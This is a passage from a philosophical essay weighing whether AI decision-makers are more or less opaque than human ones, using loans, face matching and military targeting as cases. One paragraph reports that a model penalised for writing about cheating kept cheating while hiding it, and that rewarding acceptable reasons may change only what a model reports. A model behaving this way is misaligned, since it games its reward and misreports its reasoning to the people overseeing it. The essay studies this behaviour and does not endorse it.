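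His evidence includes follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. People who had explained why they chose a face they had not actually chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a policy statement and were then led to believe they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice, and their changed opinions persisted a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

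These findings show people sticking to a choice or an opinion, which is not quite the same as applying a reason to new cases. A better test would be to show new pairs of faces to a man who had cited dark hair and check whether he now preferred dark-haired women. Peters also infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a refused applicant does not see the other applicants' files, so a loan officer could enforce the two-year rule in only one district for years before anyone noticed. Peters expects the effect to be strongest where people check each other's decisions, as they do in medicine and the courts.

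Mindshaping also affects only later decisions. It does not reveal why the officer refused the baker, and it could make the real reason harder to find. Once he has applied the two-year rule to everyone for a year, his record will seem to confirm the false reason he gave her.

Peters's second argument is about intuition. A doctor may be sure of a diagnosis without being able to explain it, because she learned explicit rules in training and later forgot them. Her judgement is opaque, but other people have examined the rules behind it. Normally, nobody has examined a learned model's correlations like that. Peters accepts that training can also instil prejudices, so a professional's intuition deserves more trust only if her training was sound. He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's.

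### Language models that give reasons

Peters's contrast depends on the explanation tool being separate from the model. But in a language model, the same parameters produce both the decision and the stated reason. A reason written before the decision can also influence it.

A bank could carry that influence over to the next applicant by saving the reason and adding it to the instructions for every later application, or by training the model to apply it. Either would bring the model closer to Peters's officer, although the bank's staff would be imposing the commitment, whereas the officer imposes it on himself, partly to avoid criticism. For the next applicant, it matters only whether the decisions actually follow the reason.

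Training a model on its stated reasons might not make its decisions fit those reasons. When Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how much weight they gave each factor, they made the reports fit the decisions, whereas mindshaping makes decisions fit the reports. Training meant to change a model's decisions may also change only what it reports. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model stopped writing about it but went on cheating. A bank that rewarded a model for citing acceptable reasons might likewise get acceptable reasons and the same decisions as before.

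A model could have a good reason for every decision and still be inconsistent. *Explainability Through Systematicity* argues that a model's principles should also fit together and not be too numerous. Two letters from a language model might each look reasonable on their own, even though one refuses the baker because her business is young and the other approves an equally young café because there is demand for one in its area.

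A bank could test for this by having the model state its reason for refusing the baker, including that reason with 100 new applications, and rerunning each one with a longer trading history and with a different district. If the reason governed the model's decisions, trading history would make a similar difference wherever the applicant lived. Language models clearly weaken Peters's claim that explanations have no effect on the system they explain, but they refute his view that people have an advantage only if tests like this show that the models apply their stated reasons consistently across cases.

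### Institutions and familiar habits

Comparing one mind with one model may be misleading. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that it ignores the social and institutional side of human reasoning. A judge, for example, hears both parties, follows rules of evidence and writes a judgment that a higher court may review. These practices can correct errors she is unable to detect in her own reasoning.

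Zerilli's team had already considered a similar objection and replied that groups often demand reasons without checking whether the reasons are any good. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as needing to make copies. Zerilli's team also pointed out that comparing a committee with a single machine is unfair, since one person would look opaque next to a committee too.

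In the Mayfield case, three more experts endorsed a wrong fingerprint match, and only a separate police force in Spain corrected it. Checks by other people are most useful when those people judge independently. An institution can also test a model and hear appeals against its decisions, so such checks are not unique to human decision-makers.

Outsiders may also understand a person through habits common in society. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that this makes human decisions easier to understand even when the decision-maker cannot give the reason. The baker's lawyer might suspect prejudice against her district because lenders have shown such prejudice before, and the lawyer would be much less likely to guess that a model for reading X-rays relied on the word "portable". But knowing common habits leads people to plausible causes,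 which may not be the real ones. The observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments often made the same mistakes as the participants.

Some legal writers defend the view that people and models are equally opaque by changing what an explanation has to do. Critics of that view say that people are not black boxes about their motives, since we can ask them why they acted and examine the answers. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that administrative law is concerned with the reasons that justify an institution's decision, which may have nothing to do with an official's private motives. If a model can justify a decision as well as an official can, they see no reason to care that it has no motives.

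Slosser and Olsen's test would give the bank no reason to look for the influence of the baker's address, because her weak accounts justified the refusal. The test is better suited to checking whether a decision was legally correct than to investigating suspected discrimination. American credit law, for example, requires a lender to give the reasons that actually produced the refusal.

### Questioning a model

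Zerilli and his co-authors wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made such an argument about discrimination in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They accept that algorithms are opaque, even mathematically, but say human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often struggle to establish whether anyone discriminated. A process that uses an algorithm, they say, can be easier to examine and question.

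Investigators can examine a model by changing its inputs. Suppose a bank's model has refused 225 applicants from one district. An investigator reruns their applications with a different district and leaves everything else the same. The model now accepts 35 of them, so she can identify the applicants for whom the district made the difference.

Suppose loan officers make the decisions instead. The investigator invents 1,000 applications in matched pairs that differ only in the address. The officers approve 310 of the 500 from other districts and 275 of the 500 from this one. Leaving chance aside, this district got 35 fewer approvals because of the address. But the investigator cannot tell which of its 225 refusals were due to the address, and she has learned even less about the real applicants whom the officers refused last year. She could ask an officer whether he would have approved the baker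 if the address had been in another district, but he would be predicting his own behavior.

Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these benefits depend on suitable rules. If the bank keeps no usable records or refuses access to them, the baker may learn more from talking to a loan officer than from a score, because she can ask him, for example, whether he knew about the flood that closed her shop.

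### Answers to the five questions

The answers to the five questions about records, reruns and reasons differ between people and models, and several also differ between language models and credit models.

| Question | Loan officer | Credit model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a record of the process? | Of what he read and wrote, but not of what he thought | Yes, if the bank keeps the input and parameters | Yes in principle, but a bank that buys access may have only the text |
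| Can someone rerun the decision with one change? | No, because he remembers the first file | Yes | Yes, but it takes many runs |
| Can it state reasons? | Yes | Only through a separate tool | Yes |
| Are the stated reasons faithful? | Often fairly accurate about listed factors in repeated choices, and less so about influences he did not notice | It depends on the tool, but reruns can check them | They often omit influences, but reruns can check them |
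| Does a stated reason affect later decisions? | Often, especially if others compare his decisions | No, unless staff change the model | Sometimes within a conversation, and later only if someone carries it over |

Models' decisions are easier to record and rerun, while people are better at keeping to a stated reason, so each is more transparent than the other in some ways. An overall score for each would depend on how much weight these criteria were given, and people who want different things from an explanation would weigh them differently.

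An inquiry into a past strike needs to know what caused one decision, so it would give most weight to the records and to whether the decision can be rerun. If the army has kept both the data and the model, the inquiry may learn more about why the software listed a man than about why an analyst nominated him. A business owner who plans to apply for a loan next year cares more about whether the bank will still apply the reason it gives her today. She may find a loan officer whose manager checks his decisions easier to predict than a model that the bank will retrain before she applies.

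## Does equal opacity call for equal standards?

Equal opacity does not always call for equal standards, even between two people. A bank may let a loan officer it has employed for twenty years decide on his own, but make a newcomer write out every decision for a manager to check. The bank cannot observe either man's thinking. It asks more of the newcomer because it does not yet know what kinds of mistakes he makes.

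The second step of the double-standard argument is that if opaque models are at least as transparent as people, it is a mistake to ask models for more transparency. The reasoning is that people already decide who gets a loan or goes to prison, so their limited transparency must be enough. This follows only if people and models are alike in everything else that affects how much transparency a decision-maker needs. Critics say they are not, and most of their objections would stand even if models and people were equally opaque.

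### Unfamiliar mistakes

Hill bases his objection on the premises that how much transparency we should require depends on how stable, uniform and safe a decision-maker's hidden processes are, and that models' hidden processes are less so than people's. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, while models change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals.

Hill's most extreme example comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI system could follow its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips. No human official would choose to do that, however little we understand her. His everyday example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but a model may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Zerilli's team had argued that bias is not unique to machines, and that compulsory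 software upgrades could do for models what continuing education does for professionals. Hill thinks this answers only the worry that models will copy existing prejudices.

He also denies applying a double standard. He says that if new kinds of humans appeared who changed as fast as models do and might care as little about human concerns, we should not entrust decisions to them either.

The evidence on people only partly supports his second premise. Human judgement is hardly uniform. Loan officers approve more mortgages on sunny days, and people's knowledge of their own reasons ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The kinds of mistakes people make are more stable. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general recognised confirmation bias and could recommend a known remedy, although the analysts had still made the mistake despite its being familiar.

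Models also differ in how unpredictable they are and how well their errors are known. A credit model with a dozen inputs has limited room for strange behaviour. A language model that reads applicants' letters has far more, and might lower an applicant's score because of a phrase that lenders have never cared about and regulators wouldn't think to check. Face-recognition programs are opaque, but NIST has tested them so heavily that their typical mistakes are probably better documented than those of most detectives.

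Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had watched for a long time. His objection is strongest against a new or newly retrained model, and weakens as a fixed version builds up a record. It also depends on the premise that asking for reasons is a good way to discover strange behaviour, but Hill warns that plausible reasons given afterwards could disguise it. Testing the model on unusual cases may reveal more than asking for reasons.

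### Things that somebody built

A developer chose the credit model's form, inputs and training data and can change them, whereas nobody designed the loan officer's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that models sometimes need more explanation than people for this kind of reason, using the Lion Air crash as their example. One can turn this into an argument about responsibility with two premises: people who build something dangerous must be able to find and repair its faults, and they cannot do so without knowing how it works.

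Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. A bank would need a very good reason to scan its officer's brain, even if it could. Inspecting a model invades no one's privacy, except perhaps that of the people whose records were used to train it.

The argument works well for a credit model, because the lender could usually have chosen a readable one with little loss of accuracy and should have to justify choosing an opaque one. It works less well for a face match. No developer can yet build a readable program that recognises faces as accurately as an opaque one, so developers cannot be held responsible for supplying readable reasons. They can still be held responsible for measuring false matches for different groups and retraining the program to reduce them, which nobody can do with an eyewitness.

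The known faults in the Minab strike came largely from an outdated database and a depleted review team rather than from any model. The Pentagon designed the targeting procedure, and armies also design the procedures that human analysts follow. An army therefore has to answer for its targeting process whether a person or a program picks the targets.

### One fault in many decisions

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin by arguing that a single arbitrary decision about a job or a loan usually wrongs nobody. Suppose an employer interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces. The decision is arbitrary because the method serves the employer's own aims badly. It would wrong a rejected applicant only if he owed it to her to pursue his own interests more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. They also doubt that he wrongs anyone if he hires by a rule that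 neither he nor the applicants can discern. They accept that explanations have other uses, such as exposing discrimination.

An arbitrary hiring rule can do more harm when many employers use it. An applicant rejected by one employer over her shoelaces can apply to another, but if they all use the same program, she may be shut out of work altogether. Excluding someone from so many jobs needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule provides none. Even a rule that makes money for employers may not justify the exclusion.

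Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use the same automated screener, HireVue. Competition between suppliers may not solve the problem if they train their systems on the same data. American medical algorithms, for example, have been trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

Their remedy is to have employers choose between models at random. Suppose 1,000 people apply for work and ten are well qualified, including Alice and Juan. One model selects all ten except Juan, and another selects all ten except Alice. If ten employers use the first model, all ten reject Juan. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random, Juan's chance of being rejected by all ten falls from 100% to 1 in 1,024, while Alice's rises from zero to the same figure. Each employer still misses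 one good applicant, so the change doesn't make hiring less accurate, and it doesn't require anyone to explain either model.

Sharing a model can also make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for a simple hiring market in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is an algorithm more accurate than the firms' recruiters that both firms will rationally adopt, although both would do better if neither did.

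Suppose, for example, that one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. The algorithm ranks the outstanding one first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. A recruiter ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so they miss her only when it ranks her last. One of them hires her 90% of the time.
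- If each firm uses its own recruiter, the first misses her 30% of the time. The second recruiter, judging independently, then prefers her to the other remaining candidate 77.5% of the time. Both miss her in 0.3 × 0.225, or about 7%, of cases, so one of them hires her about 93% of the time.

Each firm still gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both switch, they rely on the same assessment of candidates, and the market loses the independent assessment a second recruiter would provide.

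The loss in this example is small, and such losses may usually be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much welfare a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The paper does not settle the question for other kinds of market, and a small average loss would be little comfort to Juan.

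The remedy suits lending, where a baker whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another. But it would be monstrous to draw lots between two equally accurate models to decide whether to bomb a man. Creel and Hellman treat criminal justice as a special case because the stakes are so high that the state has a duty to be accurate, and the same must hold for targeting. In both settings, disagreement between models can still serve as a warning. If one model marks the man and another clears him, the army has a reason for doubt, and when in doubt the law requires it to treat him as a civilian. Police could use a second face-recognition program in the same way, though the same look-alike might fool both programs.

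People's faults do not always cancel out either. If most loan officers in a city distrust the same district, the baker will get the same answer everywhere. But one inspection of a shared model can find a fault that affects all its decisions, while an inspector would have to examine the officers one by one. Testing a widely used model to a high standard therefore takes less work per decision than testing a person to the same standard.

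### Consideration for the person affected

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue in a 2025 paper that anyone making a serious decision about a person owes her due consideration. Roughly, this means taking care to learn the facts that bear on her case and weighing them properly. A decision-maker who simply acts on an output he cannot explain may be unable to tell whether anyone or anything has done this. On their view, he can then wrong her even if the output is correct.

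A loan officer who passes on a baker's poor credit score does not know whether it reflects the flood that closed her shop, so he cannot claim to have considered the flood. A detective who arrests a man on a face match alone, without asking where he was that day, also fails to consider the facts of the person's case, as does a military officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds.

But none of these people needed an explanation of the model to do better. The loan officer could have read the accounts, the detective could have checked work records, and the targeting officer could have opened the file. They can treat an unexplained score as one piece of evidence among others if they know how often it is wrong. A loan officer who refuses the baker because he dislikes her district also violates the duty, without using a model. The duty is the same for everyone, though an opaque model makes it easier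 to neglect.

Creel and Hellman's view raises the harder question of whether a private lender owes applicants a general duty to decide sensibly. A state plainly owes more to the people it arrests or kills than an employer with an arbitrary preference, such as for purple shoelaces, owes to job applicants. Lenders fall somewhere between, and people who disagree about what a bank owes its applicants will probably disagree about this objection too.

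### What it costs to demand reasons

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* warns that some proposed rules could hold models to a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. A high standard can make models less accurate. The loss is usually small for tables of financial data but could be large for faces. If courts rejected every face comparison that nobody could explain, they would have to give up the best programs, as well as witnesses and detectives, who often cannot explain their comparisons faithfully.

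*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) recounts a related argument about medicine that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not fully understand why lithium steadies patients' moods. Good theories can also mislead. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this would stop cancer returning, and patients suffered for it until trials showed the theory was wrong. London concluded that a blanket preference for simple models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice".

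Hatherley and colleagues use the same phrase to argue against him. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor interprets it properly and acts on it, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand may save more lives. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge for themselves. The software did not need to be very accurate for that purpose.

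London's comparison also depends on the kind of evidence that supports a drug. In a clinical trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not others, and measure what happens to both groups. They can come close to this for face matching by testing it on photographs of known people. A lender can follow the borrowers it accepts but does not learn whether those it refused would have repaid. An army may never find out for certain whom it killed. The argument for trusting results without reasons is therefore strongest for face matches and weakest for strikes, even if the models are equally opaque.

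The cases also differ morally. A patient takes aspirin for her own benefit and can refuse it, whereas the baker, the suspect and the man on the target list bear the consequences of somebody else's decision and have not agreed to rely on the model's average success.

### The red sports car

Babic and colleagues would demand a justification instead of an explanation. They hold that people can trust a model nobody can explain, as long as it is reliable and someone can give good moral reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

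To show that transparency is not enough, they imagine a simple rule for allocating donated organs. Everyone can read the rule, and it weighs all the proper medical factors, but it reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by one tenth if he drives a red sports car. Understanding this rule would make people trust it less. They conclude that understanding is not sufficient for trust, and that it is not necessary either, because people trust familiar painkillers without understanding how they work.

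They compare their approach to that of an appeals judge, who asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover her private motives. For an organ queue, the review would examine how the organs are allocated. In their example, an algorithm ranks 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties below 50 white patients in their fifties who are in poor health. The man in position 57 can demand that somebody defend the ranking, and explaining the algorithm's arithmetic would not justify it.

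They think battlefield decisions and the distribution of scarce goods need this, but individual trades by a fast trading program do not. For decisions in between, people might be able to ask for a justification, much as they can appeal against a judgment. Having to justify a decision limits the decision-maker's power by giving others something to criticise. It can also show respect for the person who loses by the decision.

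The red sports car example is a problem for their own position, because people find that fault by reading the rule. Suppose an opaque model applied the same penalty when ranking 1,000 patients, 20 of whom drive red sports cars. If the penalty cut each driver's chance of an organ from 50% to 45%, on average one of them would miss out on an organ he would otherwise have received. A reviewer who looked only at the results would not notice. An engineer could find the penalty by rerunning cases with a different car, but only if she thought to test for cars. Transparency can therefore be the only practical way to discover that a rule is unfair, even though it does not make the rule fair.

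The comparison with appeals has a similar limit. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that evidence that a judge took a bribe would matter even if her written reasons were sound. The baker's complaint about her district is more like the bribery case than an ordinary appeal, because a good justification would not answer it.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of a model can improve users' understanding of how it behaves and help doctors justify decisions they base on it. That is plausible when a doctor can check the explanation against the patient, but the argument is weaker when the explanation is in a letter to a loan applicant who has no way to check it.

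### An officer who can never say why

A hypothetical officer is always more accurate than her colleagues but can never give a reason for her judgements, because she does not know how she reaches them.

If she compares faces for the police, she resembles super-recognisers, people who are unusually good at recognising faces. Nobody would insist that she explain her judgements. A careful police force would test her on pairs of photographs as poor in quality as those in its cases and record how often she was wrong when she said she was sure. It would keep the suspect's criminal record from her until she had answered, and would not arrest anyone on her word alone. These precautions make just as much sense for a face-recognition program.

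If she works in a bank, her accuracy is not enough. Suppose 5% of her colleagues' borrowers default, but only 4% of hers do. One in ten of her colleagues' borrowers lives in a district where 14% default, and 4% of the others default. She could get her better result by refusing everyone from that district, including the 86% who would have repaid. To find out whether she does this, her manager would have to send her matched applications that differ only in district. She also could not give the specific reasons that United States law requires for a refusal. The bank might let her choose which files deserve a closer look and have a colleague decide from the accounts.

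A credit model should meet the same demands as a human loan officer. This equal standard could favour the model, because some of the demands are easier to meet when the bank can rerun the model on past applications that were refused.

If she nominates people for strikes, the first difficulty is knowing whether she is more accurate than her colleagues. She may have made only a few dozen comparable judgements, and the army may have confirmed few of them. Even if she were right 95% of the time and her colleagues 90%, one in 20 of the people she named would be the wrong person. Her word could be a reason to investigate someone, but neither it nor a score from a model with the same record could replace the evidence about him that a commander has to check.

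A trading firm would ask the least of her. It would limit how much she could lose and watch for signs of manipulation, but it would not expect her to explain each trade.

The demands so far depend more on the decision, and on whether anyone can check the results, than on whether a person or a model decides. But suppose a company could copy the loan officer ten thousand times, place a copy in every bank and alter all the copies overnight. Regulators would then have good reason to ask for more than they ask of a single employee, including tests of each new version before it assessed applicants, a stored copy of the old version in case of complaints, and a requirement that some lenders use a different judge. These demands would be fair even though she was human and no more opaque than before. They apply most strongly to a firm whose model screens applicants for half the banks in a country, and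 much less to a lender that uses one small, unchanging model in a single branch.
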